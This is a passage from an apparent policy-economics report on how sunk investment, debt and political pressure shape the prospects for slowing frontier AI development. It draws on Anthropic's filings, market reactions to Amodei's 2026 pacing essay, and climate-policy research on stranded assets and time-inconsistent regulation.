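| Low cap on training runs | Fall | Largest sites fall | Weaken slightly | Fall | Fall |
| Limit on capability growth | Little change | Little change | Little change | Fall | Fall slightly |
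| No new data centres | Rise | Finished rise, unfinished fall | Construction loans weaken | Mixed | Fall to replacements |
| Quota on chip production | Rise | Those awaiting chips fall | Loans on chips strengthen | Mixed | Fall most |
| Most chips switched off | Fall sharply | Fall | Weaken sharply | Fall sharply | Fall sharply |

The two limits on supply would have mixed effects on developers' shares, because a company that could not expand would also have less to fear from competitors and could charge more for what it had.

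### Could a developer still pay its bills?

Whether a loss of expected growth turns into missed payments depends on how much a developer earns relative to what it has promised to pay. A simple measure of this is its cover:

cover = (revenue − running costs) / contracted payments due

A developer with cover above 1 can meet its contracts from its income. One with cover below 1 has to use savings or raise new money. Running costs exclude the contracted compute to avoid counting it twice.

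Anthropic's filed figures allow a rough test. Suppose its revenue stopped growing at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. In the second quarter it took in $11.6 billion, spent $5.6 billion on compute and made an operating profit of about $1 billion, so everything else cost about $5 billion, or $20 billion a year. Its cover for the twelve months to September 2027 would be

(68 − 20) / 70.7 = 0.68

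Anthropic would be about $23 billion short, which its savings would easily cover. Its income would still be almost six times its chip lease payments of roughly $8.2 billion a year, so lenders who looked only at that lease would see little danger.

The payments then rise. Anthropic expects to pay another $381 billion between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year if spread evenly, and cover would fall to 0.41. On these assumptions, its cash would run out in the spring of 2029. The $100 billion it was expected to raise in its share sale would carry it to about October 2030. Ending the SpaceX agreements early could make its cash last longer, as this might save some $95 billion if the filed total counts them in full. But its other costs probably rose along with its revenue in the third quarter, so the real cover would be somewhat lower.

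A speed limit would have a quite different result. If revenue stayed flat for a year and then grew by 50 per cent a year, with other costs rising in proportion, Anthropic would earn almost exactly enough to make every payment up to the end of 2030. Its revenue in 2030 would be about $260 billion, at least $85 billion below what PitchBook thought the $965 billion valuation required, and by October Anthropic was expected to list at around twice that valuation. Under a wide range of limits, therefore, suppliers and lenders would be paid in full and shareholders would still lose heavily. Growth of 50 per cent a year would be an enormous slowdown for a company whose first-half revenue had just risen fourteenfold.

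### Share prices after Amodei's essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Altman and Musk quickly backed him. On Monday, shares in AI infrastructure suppliers fell around the world. Nvidia closed down 3.4 per cent, Broadcom 4.8 per cent and the memory chip maker Micron 5.3 per cent, according to 郑 (2026), in *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*. The German chipmaker Infineon lost 7.7 per cent. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix lost over 6 per cent, and suppliers of data centre equipment such as Siemens Energy also fell, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). That article reported a 10 per cent fall in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, while The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reported 13 per cent.

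Shares in the companies that buy the chips did much better. In morning trading Alphabet was up almost 2 per cent, Microsoft 1.6 per cent and Meta 1.4 per cent, although Amazon was down 1.6 per cent (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building and collect the returns on what they had already built. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which sharply increased its cash flow. If he is right, the companies that have sunk the most money into data centres are among those with the least to fear from a slowdown. Neoclouds, which also own chips but depend on constant expansion, fell with the chipmakers.

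Other things were moving markets that day. Oil had passed $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5 per cent, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Nvidia had already fallen about 5 per cent in the four trading days before the essay. The same worry may have caused some of that fall, since an Anthropic researcher had resigned that week with a public warning about AI, but share prices alone are not enough to separate the causes.

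The damage was also small by Nvidia's standards. It lost $177 billion of market value on 14 September, but it had gained $442 billion on 27 August after forecasting revenue growth of about 70 per cent. Venema (2026) reported in *Stocks Soar as Fed Uncertainty Fades* that technology shares were surging again by 17 September as bond yields eased. Nvidia set a record on 6 October, so the fall lasted about three weeks at most.

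This is weak evidence about what a real limit would do, because few investors thought one was coming. President Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax on the same day, and Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services told Reuters that he wanted to see cancelled orders before he believed in a slowdown. A share price should fall by the loss a limit would cause, multiplied by the rise in the limit's probability. If the essay raised the chance of a lasting limit by 10 percentage points and caused all of Nvidia's 3.4 per cent fall, investors expected such a limit to cut Nvidia's value by about a third. If it raised the chance by only 5 points, they expected a cut of about two-thirds.

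Nvidia then suffered a loss of that size with no limit in place. Its shares nearly halved after 6 October and on 1 December were still 34 per cent below their record, according to AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). AP attributed the sell-off mainly to doubts that AI would earn enough to justify the investment. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) also pointed to fears that higher interest rates would curb spending on data centres. Shares jumped in late November when Jensen Huang unexpectedly returned as Nvidia's chief executive. Investors' expectations had fallen sharply while the equipment was earning more than ever. Rents on older chips kept rising, and South Korea's exports more than doubled from a year earlier to a record $121.6 billion in November, largely because of chips.

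### Would a pause end in an AI winter?

An AI winter is a long period in which funders lose faith and research shrinks, as happened in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s. Some people who take the risks of AI seriously oppose a pause because they think it would cause another AI winter. They argue that investors have paid for uninterrupted growth, so even a temporary halt would make them doubt future growth. Developers could then no longer sell shares to cover their contracts. Their suppliers would default, lenders would refuse new projects, and researchers and chip engineers would find other work. Once the limit ended, nobody would want to fund a restart. James Humphries of Mindset Wealth Management made a similar point from an investor's perspective, telling Reuters that AI infrastructure shares had "virtually zero margin of error" for a speed limit.

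The forum essay *What happens if we have another AI winter* describes another risk that should concern supporters of a slowdown. Many AI safety donors hold much of their wealth in AI shares, so a crash could cut funding for safety research just as the public turned against the people who had warned about AI.

The argument is strongest for a long halt that stops revenue from growing. Anthropic, with a cover of 0.68 and later 0.41, would eventually have to default, renegotiate or find investors willing to pay for past commitments. Neoclouds would reach that point much sooner. But the AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up within about a year if the United States stopped, so a purely American pause would probably be short. Anthropic could get through a pause of that length on its savings. An international agreement could last for years or decades, which makes the fear of a winter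 much more reasonable.

Experience in 2026 suggests that investment is sturdier than the argument assumes. Yicai, which published 郑's report, ran a headline on 19 August saying that OpenAI was suspending frontier training for two weeks, and Nvidia's record-setting run came afterwards. The sell-off in October and November hurt confidence far more than a short pause would have to, yet companies still issued about $80 billion of AI-related debt in November. Earlier AI winters followed promises that had produced few paying customers, whereas Anthropic alone now takes in $68 billion a year from models that a pause would leave on sale. However, two months of falling share prices cannot show how lenders would behave after two years of flat revenue.

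Money might also move to rival developers instead of disappearing. The technology analyst Dan Ives argued in September that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and the Chinese laboratory Z.AI raised $5 billion on the weekend of Amodei's essay. A limit that bound everyone would prevent this, and it could also improve the leaders' finances. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation republished by EconoTimes, suggests that a pause would give overstretched laboratories a chance to recover their costs and concentrate on profit. Erik Kratz, the chief investment officer of Arena Private Wealth, thought credible safety rules would make long-term investment in data centres easier to justify.

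Supporters of pacing worry more about a sudden burst of progress than about an AI winter. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave large amounts of compute that nobody was using to improve AI, which it likens to dry tinder. If the agreement collapsed, developers could return all of it to training at once, and progress could be extremely fast. A limit on training that let companies keep buying chips would increase this danger. A halt to new chips would reduce it, because existing chips would age and fail without being replaced, but it would also do the most harm to the chipmakers that any later recovery would depend on.

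## How financial exposure becomes political pressure

Financial exposure can block a law only if the people who would lose money lobby, donate or vote to stop it, or if officials hold back because they fear the damage. Political scientists have studied both routes in climate policy, where owners of oil fields and coal plants have resisted limits on emissions for decades.

### Owners on both sides

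Colgan, Green and Hale (2021), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, argue that scholars have relied too much on free riding, in which each country waits for the others to cut emissions. They describe climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that would lose value if governments cut emissions, such as oil fields and coal plants, and owners of assets that would lose value if governments didn't, such as coastal property and fisheries. They count labour as an asset, including a coal miner's skills.

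In this theory, the more valuable a group's assets are, the more power it has. Some of that power comes from lobbying. The five largest private oil companies spent more than $200 million a year on it. The rest is what Colgan and colleagues call structural power: officials avoid harming an industry that the economy depends on, even if its owners never ask them for anything. Until the mid-1990s, fossil-fuel owners put little effort into fighting environmentalists. They relied on their importance to the economy and cast doubt on the science, and mobilised in earnest only when demands for climate policy grew. A small lobbying budget can therefore be a sign that an industry's owners feel safe.

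Political power shifts as assets gain or lose value, so a policy that shrinks an industry also weakens its ability to lobby against the next one. Chips lose value quickly, so this could happen within a few years, but only if companies stopped buying new ones.

Colgan and colleagues call politics "existential" when owners could entirely lose something of central importance to them. Most proposals to limit frontier AI threaten much smaller losses, because developers would keep their finished models and the revenue from them. An indefinite ban on superintelligence would come closer to that kind of loss, at least for a company whose plans depend on AI that improves itself.

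The theory also implies that owners threatened by inaction will organise, but van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) point out that they mostly haven't. Insurers keep supporting fossil-fuel investment, threatened ski resorts rarely campaign for climate action, and highly exposed coastal states vote for parties that deny climate change. Organised opposition is likely to be similarly weak in AI. An AI catastrophe would harm almost everyone, but few people own assets whose prices would fall beforehand as a warning. Many people also have interests on both sides, such as workers whose pension funds hold Nvidia shares and whose jobs AI may replace. The most visibly organised opponents live near data centres and object mainly to the buildings and the power bills.

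### Who would bear the losses

In *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (2022), Semieniuk, Holden and eight colleagues traced losses from 43,439 oil and gas production sites through a network of 1.8 million companies to the people and governments who ultimately own them. They assumed that investors suddenly came to believe the net-zero pledges of the European Union and East Asia. The resulting loss of profits over the next fifteen years, discounted at 6 per cent, was $1.4 trillion.

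About 39 per cent of this loss arose at sites in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but owners in those countries bore 55 per cent of it. Governments held about a third of the total and private individuals more than half. Pension funds directly owned $90 billion. In the United States, the richest tenth of households held about 82 per cent of the losses, but this was only 0.4 per cent of their wealth. Semieniuk and Holden thought these households might still use their influence to lobby for compensation.

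For AI, the chain would start with developers and chipmakers and end with many of the same savers. The table gives the available figures. Adding them up would count some money several times, because one company's promise to pay is often another's security for a loan.

| Who is exposed | Size of the exposure | What a slowdown could cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | $900.9 billion of commitments at Anthropic alone | Expected profits, and rent on unused compute |
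| Large cloud companies | About $795 billion of investment in 2026 by the top five | Rent from developers, though they could save on new building |
| Chipmakers | Most of their future orders, plus backstops such as Broadcom's, of up to $29 billion | Sales they have planned for |
| Lenders | About $599 billion of AI-related debt issued in 2026 | Repayment, mainly from neoclouds and unfinished sites |
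| Insurers and pension funds | A share of that debt, and of AI companies' stock | Part of their investment returns |
| Utilities | A projected $1.4 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2030, for all customers | Income to repay new power plants and lines |
| Local governments | Varies greatly by place | Property tax and construction jobs |
| Households | About 62 per cent of Americans own shares | Savings, and possibly higher power bills |

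The figures for utilities and households come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025). It also cites a survey in which about 54 per cent of people with incomes between $30,000 and $80,000 had investment accounts. Broad ownership gives politicians a reason to worry about share prices. But most of these accounts are probably small, and if AI losses fell as unevenly as fossil-fuel losses, the richest households would bear most of them.

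Local exposure can be far more concentrated. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them. The county taxes the computers as well as the buildings, and the computers' taxable value falls every year. Its income therefore depends on owners who keep replacing their equipment. A halt to chip purchases would hurt its budget within a few years, even if every data centre stayed open.

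Utilities have less reason to fight a slowdown. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin that if data centres closed, some utilities would probably ask regulators to let them recover the cost from all their customers. If regulators agreed, those customers would have a financial stake in the data centres that they had not chosen. Regulators had already approved about $29 billion of rate increases in the first half of 2025, up from $12 billion a year earlier.

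### How much of American growth depends on AI

Estimates of AI's contribution to American economic growth range from almost nothing to nearly all of it. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated in September 2025 that without investment in computing equipment and software, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 per cent in the first half of that year. By the same calculation, Gizmodo reports, this investment accounted for 92 per cent of growth. The category covers all business computing, so it is much broader than AI. Bloomberg Economics estimated AI's own contribution at about one percentage point after allowing for imports, according to an article that Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished. That was more than half of the growth in that period.

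A year later, Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributed 1.3 percentage points of the roughly 2 per cent growth over three quarters to AI investment. Apollo helped finance Anthropic's chip lease, so it has an interest in the boom. But in October its economist Torsten Slok found no financial payoff from AI outside the big technology companies, according to Lichtenberg's *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (2026).

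All of these figures come from adding up one kind of spending and comparing it with total growth. A government considering a slowdown needs to know how fast the economy would grow without that spending, which these figures don't measure.

Imports account for much of the gap. GDP counts only what a country produces, so if an American company buys a $3 million rack of chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $3 million, net exports fall by $3 million and GDP stays the same. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had followed its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 actual spending was above that trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. Furman assumed that three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, so the direct effect was

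1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3% of GDP

The full simulation also gave about 0.3 per cent. It included the further spending that construction creates and the higher interest rates that the Federal Reserve would set in response.

Some of the workers, credit and electricity that go into data centres would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Yglesias (2026) objects in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that people subtract data centres from GDP while holding the rest of the economy fixed, and Furman made a similar point in Fortune (2025). Outside computers, communications equipment and data centres, American private investment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Non-residential construction, excluding data centres and power, fell by 13 per cent in a year. AI is unlikely to be the only cause, but some of this activity would probably return if AI stopped competing for money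 and workers.

Rising share prices lead households to spend more. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Including the stock boom doubles Furman's estimate to 0.6 per cent of GDP, with unemployment about 0.3 points lower. In the model, losing both the building boom and the AI stock gains would cut growth by about half a point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Banks expect growth of 1.9 to 2.5 per cent in 2027, according to 凤凰网, so this loss would not cause a recession.

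Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, reached a similar conclusion, that an AI pullback could slow US growth without causing a recession. Its group chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimated that a pullback would reduce growth by about 0.3 percentage points. His colleague Stephen Brown argued that data centres take so long to build that projects under way would continue, and that technology companies have hired too few people for job cuts to matter much. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) adds the condition that demand for AI services stays firm. A limit on training that left companies free to serve customers would be more likely to meet this condition than an order to switch off chips.

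Other economists have doubted the larger claims from the start. Goldman Sachs thought AI had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025. In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute rejects the idea that AI spending alone kept the country out of recession. Growth was 2.2 per cent in 2025, close to the 2.4 per cent average of the previous five years. A slowdown would also not sacrifice large productivity gains already under way. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI's effects on productivity and jobs still appeared small, although this is weak evidence about the gains that faster progress might bring later.

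The case for fearing a recession depends on the stock market. Gita Gopinath, formerly the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. By a common rule of thumb, households spend about three cents less a year for each dollar they lose, so their spending would fall by $600 billion, or about 1.8 per cent of GDP, three times the effect Furman estimated for the whole boom. Furman's simulation could miss this kind of crash because people in the model change their expectations gradually, according to past patterns, and do not panic. Bank of America's economists also warn that a collapse in AI investment would lower share prices, consumer spending and employment, and raise the risk of recession.

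Gopinath's scenario, though, is a fall across the whole market, and the autumn of 2026 was a partial test of a smaller one. Nvidia's shares had lost a third of their value by early December, when the banks published their forecasts, yet those forecasts still had the economy growing. A long halt would be a larger shock than a few bad weeks and might come with a wider crash, but the evidence does not support the claim that any AI slowdown would bring a recession.

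Shearing expects more of the damage to fall on Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment. Their governments would have stronger economic reasons than the US government to oppose a limit on chip production. They are also among the governments whose cooperation such a limit would most need.

### The growth argument in Washington

Politicians were using the larger estimates of AI's contribution to growth while economists were still debating them. In November 2025 President Trump wrote that AI investment was making the American economy the "hottest" in the world and that state regulation threatened this "Growth Engine". He wanted a single federal standard in place of fifty state ones. On 24 November David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth. He added, "A reversal would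 risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards."

This is a clear example of structural power, since an official publicly warned about harm to the industry without any owner having to ask. Yglesias thinks similar reasoning lay behind the administration's decision to present itself as the industry's greatest friend instead of reassuring voters about electricity prices. Sacks's remark doesn't prove that fear of recession was his main motive. He had been a technology investor and already opposed heavy regulation, so growth figures may have been a convenient argument. Those figures also count future investment, so a government that fears for next year's growth is protecting spending that is almost the opposite of a sunk cost.

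Less than three weeks earlier, Sacks had been much less protective of individual companies. On 5 November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped for a government "backstop" that would make it cheaper to borrow for chips. The remark caused an outcry, and within hours Friar said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had confused her point. The next day Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI and said that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres.

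OpenAI had nevertheless asked for public support in a letter to the White House science office on 27 October. The company proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and grid equipment, and offering loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers. Helping an industry to build is different from rescuing a company that has built too much, as Altman argued, but both shift some of the risk to taxpayers.

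The episode suggests that officials in Washington face little pressure to rescue a single indebted developer but strong pressure to protect the investment boom as a whole. A lender to one neocloud probably cannot count on a rescue. If a limit threatened every neocloud and chipmaker at once, officials would have much more reason to weaken it or pay compensation.

AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the bailout has already begun. The institute, a critic of the large technology companies, lists tax subsidies for data centres, federal investments in AI companies, help with sales to other governments and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. The paper defines a bailout as something that prevents a collapse, but most of these measures encourage expansion. They still matter for a slowdown, because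 each gives the government a stake in the industry's growth.

### Lobbying and election spending

Technology investors and executives also pay for influence directly. Leading the Future, a group of political committees launched in August 2025, had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It campaigns for a single national AI framework and against strict state laws. The first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Meta had committed about $65 million to its own state election committees by February 2026.

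Spending on lobbyists is smaller. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Even $125 million is less than 0.02 per cent of what the five largest cloud companies expected to invest in 2026. A company with only a modest fear of regulation could easily afford these sums, so the amounts are weak evidence of how much it fears a slowdown.

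The visible evidence suggests that the campaign money comes mainly from people defending expected profits and their freedom to operate. The New York bill would not have idled any chips, so someone concerned only with repaying a data centre loan would have had little reason to fight it, while someone who wanted to stop every kind of restraint on AI from becoming established would have had a strong one. Many of the best-known donors are also founders and venture investors, whose wealth is mostly in shares that depend on future growth. Apollo, Broadcom and the neoclouds have far more money tied up in equipment or loans, yet they have been much less prominent in the campaign. They may be lobbying quietly, or relying on structural power as oil companies once did.

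The industry's donors also disagree. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic has some of the largest compute commitments in the industry, but the donation put it on the opposite side from Leading the Future.

### When companies ask for limits

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a slower pace since then, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that capital blocks a slowdown. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, thinks these calls are less of a sacrifice than they look. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he grants that Amodei probably means what he says but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. For instance, Anthropic already does much of the testing it wants the law to require of its competitors. Embedded evaluators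 with desks at the company but no government powers would be paid much less than the people they were checking, and would soon want to work there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

Climate politics gives this suspicion some support. Colgan and colleagues note that fossil-fuel owners sometimes endorse green rules that hurt their competitors more, and that Exxon backed a modest carbon tax to prevent stricter regulation. An AI company that expected regulation would have the same reason to help write a mild version.

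Karpf also wrote that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. The sale did slip by a few weeks, but that is a small sacrifice. The speed limits that Amodei proposed in November are stronger evidence of sincerity, because they would restrict the self-improvement that Anthropic's business plan seems to depend on. A purely self-interested company would probably have proposed only testing and audits. However, Amodei rejected a halt, the limit that would cost Anthropic most.

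Sunk investment can even give owners a reason to want a mild slowdown, since a slower pace could help their existing chips and models hold their value. But they would fight a ban on serving customers. Heavy investment may therefore make a mild slowdown easier to enact than a halt, and opposition to a halt does not show that the industry would defeat every limit.

### State moves against data centres

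In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, covering those above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills agreed that a pause was justified but vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The town expected jobs and tax revenue from the data centre, which had not yet been built, so the veto protected hoped-for investment more than money already spent.

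Mills's objection was narrow, and the wider movement has continued. Texas has far more data centres than Maine, yet Gina Hinojosa, who won its governorship in November, is seeking a pause on new data centre construction, EconoTimes reported. By late 2025, nearly 30 states had proposed or approved special electricity rates for data centres and other very large customers. These measures suggest that large investments do not always bring political protection.

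Rising power bills help to explain local opposition to data centres. When a utility spreads the cost of new power lines over millions of customers, each pays too little to bother organising, while the data centre owner has a strong reason to lobby. When bills rise sharply in a few counties, opponents there have as much reason to organise as the owner has to lobby. But a moratorium on building data centres would slow frontier AI only gradually, and owners of finished ones might privately welcome it because it would make their chips scarcer.

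### How to tell whether capital is the cause

Some people oppose limits on AI because they fear that China would take the lead, and others because they believe that faster AI would cure diseases and make everyone richer. An investor who believes all of this will oppose a limit without thinking about debt, so wealthy people's opposition to limits cannot show that their investments are the reason. The table shows some circumstances in which financial motives and these other motives lead to different behaviour.

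| What happens | If sunk investment is the cause | If expected profits are | If rivalry with China is | If belief in AI's benefits is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verified limit also binds China | Resistance continues | Continues | Mostly ends | Continues |
| Government covers losses on existing equipment and contracts | Mostly ends | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| A rule limits growth but leaves all machines in use | Little resistance | Strong resistance | Depends on China | Strong resistance |
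| Companies differ in debt and minimum payments | The most committed resist most | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference |

Offering to cover owners' losses would be the most revealing test of whether sunk investment causes their resistance to a slowdown, because it would change what they stand to lose without changing China's behaviour or AI's benefits. No government has made such an offer. Owners would exaggerate their objections to get a better price, but if they still resisted a generous offer, that would be strong evidence that sunk investment was not the cause.

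Anthropic's commitments roughly doubled between early September and November 2026, by published counts, yet Amodei asked for more regulation over that period than he had the year before. He also thought the danger had grown, so commitments may still have had an effect, but the case shows that other concerns can outweigh them. Trump and Sacks cited economic growth rather than owners' losses, which fits a fear of losing future investment better than an attempt to protect money already spent.

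Votes in Congress could provide a more systematic test. Democrats won both houses in November, according to 凤凰网, and the new Congress may vote on bills to limit frontier AI. If sunk investment matters, legislators whose districts contain finished data centres that are not yet paid off should oppose these bills more than colleagues in the same party whose districts contain only proposed ones. Researchers would need to separate the two groups carefully, because a legislator who hopes for a new data centre may oppose the bills as strongly as one with an existing data centre to protect.

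## How expected rules change what gets built

Investors decide what to build partly by guessing what governments will do. If they expect a lasting limit on frontier AI, they build less, so the limit leaves less investment stranded when it arrives. If they expect governments to back down, they build more, which gives governments more reason to back down. The sunk investment that makes a slowdown harder therefore exists partly because investors doubt that one will come. Economists have modelled this feedback loop for carbon taxes and tested parts of it on coal.

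### A government that cannot bind itself

Suppose a plant costs 80 to build, earns 100 above its running costs over its life, and does 60 of harm to the public. The government gives equal weight to the owner's money and the public's harm. Before construction, it should forbid the plant, because the owner's gain of 20 is less than the harm. After construction, closing the plant would spare the public 60 but cost the owner 100, so the government should let it run. The same reversal happens whenever the harm is between 20 and 100. If the government announces in advance that it will close the plant, a company that works this out will build anyway. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the government would want to abandon it later even if it had learned nothing new.

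If the harm were 120, the government would close even a finished plant. The company would foresee this and not build. Nobody loses an investment in either case.

Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer (2020), in *All or nothing*, reached a similar result with a model of carbon taxes in the energy sector. The government announces a tax, investors decide what to build, and the government then chooses the tax it will actually charge, weighing the climate, revenue and the profits of firms that lobby it. Once the plants exist, it may cut the tax to protect their owners, or raise it because the owners can no longer avoid it by not building. Because investors foresee this, the tax ends up either at zero or so high that nobody invests in fossil energy.

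The outcome depends on how much political power the owners of land and fossil deposits have. The lobbying power of energy firms and the government's need for revenue make no difference. A likely reason is that firms can invest elsewhere if they foresee a tax, while land and coal seams can't move. According to *Landowners play a decisive role in the success of climate policy* (2019), a statement from MCC, the Berlin institute where the three economists worked, landowners benefit from climate policy because wind, solar and bioenergy need a lot of land.

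In AI, the nearest equivalents to land are chip factories and sites with large grid connections, which take years to reproduce. Their owners mostly gain when AI expands, so few would gain from restraint the way landowners gain from wind farms. Owners of finished data centres are an exception, because they would benefit from a ban on new ones. If the model applies to AI, it points towards either no limit or a limit on construction. But its extreme result depends on investors having perfect foresight, and real investors sometimes guess wrong, which is why stranded assets exist.

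Jan Steckel told MCC that governments would be less likely to reverse a tax on carbon-intensive investment than a tax on emissions. By the same reasoning, a limit on buying chips or building data centres should last longer than a limit on using them, because it applies before anyone owns an asset to protect.

Governments can also try to limit their own power to change a policy later. *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2004) describes a government that sets a high carbon tax to make firms buy cleaner technology, then cuts it to lower energy prices and win votes. Firms that expect the cut don't invest. The paper takes its remedy from monetary policy, where governments let a central bank set interest rates. Steckel similarly proposed, in *Climate policy & stranded assets* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research), that an independent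 institution adjust the path of carbon prices.

An independent AI regulator could set speed limits in the same way, but it might commit to a rule that turns out to be wrong. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) simulated a regulator that fixes how a developer divides its compute before anyone knows how well safety research works. Committing early made outcomes only slightly worse, unless safety research also made models more capable. That exception could matter a great deal, since some safety research does make models more capable.

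### The green paradox

In 2008 the economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that a climate policy announced for later could raise emissions now, an effect he called the green paradox. Suppose a mine owner can make a profit of 50 on a tonne of coal today or 98 in ten years. At an interest rate of 7 per cent, the two profits are worth the same. If a carbon tax will cut the later profit to 60, that profit is worth only about 30 today, so the owner earns more by digging up the coal now. When many owners do this, coal gets cheaper and power stations burn more of it.

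*Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) tested the idea on the US Acid Rain Program. President George H. W. Bush signed a cap on sulphur dioxide in November 1990, but it took effect only in January 1995, starting with 263 of the dirtiest generating units. Mine owners therefore had four years to sell coal, especially high-sulphur coal, before demand fell.

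Coal on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price without a long contract, was about 9 per cent cheaper in 1990–92 than in the three years before. The discount for sulphur content grew by about 40 per cent. Plants awaiting the cap did not buy more coal than similar plants that earlier rules already restricted, and the coal they bought became cleaner, if anything. The exceptions were plants that bought more than 40 per cent of their coal on the spot market, which bought roughly 14 to 17 per cent more relative to other plants awaiting the cap. Long contracts kept the rest from buying more at the low prices. The fall in price is less certain, because it comes from comparing earlier years with later ones, and other changes in the coal market may have contributed.

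Unlike coal, compute cannot be stored, so a developer cannot use up next year's supply early. But it can move chips from serving customers to training and keep the resulting model. If a government announces a cap on training runs 18 months ahead, about as long as most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft would take to come into effect, a developer that finishes a very large run just before the deadline will own a model that no rival can legally match. The stricter the cap, the more valuable that last run becomes. A long notice period could therefore cause the burst of progress that the cap was meant to prevent.

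Companies that fear a rule can also buy chips early, and some have done so. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they expected the United States to tighten its export controls. The United States restricted the chip they were buying, the A800, that October. Stockpiling on this scale would be harder during the present shortage, because a rush to buy would mostly raise prices and send the available chips to the companies with the most cash.

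### Investors who hold back

An expected rule can also reduce building. *Coal phase-out* (PIK, 2018) reports simulations by a team led by Nico Bauer in which investors began to leave coal power about ten years before a carbon price took effect, cutting emissions by 5 to 20 per cent before the policy started. Oil producers extracted oil faster, as Sinn predicted, but the effect was much smaller. Total emissions rose only when the carbon price came very late, for example after 2050, and was very low. However, the simulations assume that governments can commit years ahead and that investors believe them, and *All or nothing* gives investors good reason to doubt them.

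Bauer's investors hold back because they have not yet spent their money and would need decades to earn it back, whereas the mine owner already has the coal. Chips fall somewhere between the two. A chip whose income falls by 30 per cent a year earns 79 per cent of its five-year income in the first three years. A data centre building that earns the same rent every year for 20 years earns only 15 per cent of its income in the first three. A credible rule due in three years would therefore do little to discourage chip purchases, but it could make a new data centre a poor investment. Because new chips need data centres to house them, building fewer data centres would eventually mean fewer chips.

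Uncertainty about a future rule can be enough to delay construction, as van Wijnbergen's *Should Carbon Taxes be Pre-Announced?* explains for carbon taxes. Suppose a site costs 100 and will be worth 150 if there is no limit and 70 if there is one, with equal chances. Building now gains 10 on average. Waiting to learn the rule, and building only if there is no limit, gains 25 on average. Van Wijnbergen recommends announcing the tax path in advance so that companies stop waiting and move their money into cleaner industries. A government that wanted less construction could leave the rule uncertain.

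Waiting to build is expensive during a compute shortage, because a fully used data centre can repay its cost in about a year. Investors don't seem to be holding back much, since AI-related borrowing recovered in November 2026, the same month that Amodei asked for a law with speed limits in his second essay on pacing. They may think the law won't pass, expect to earn their money back before it does, or expect a government to cover their losses.

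### What German shareholders expected

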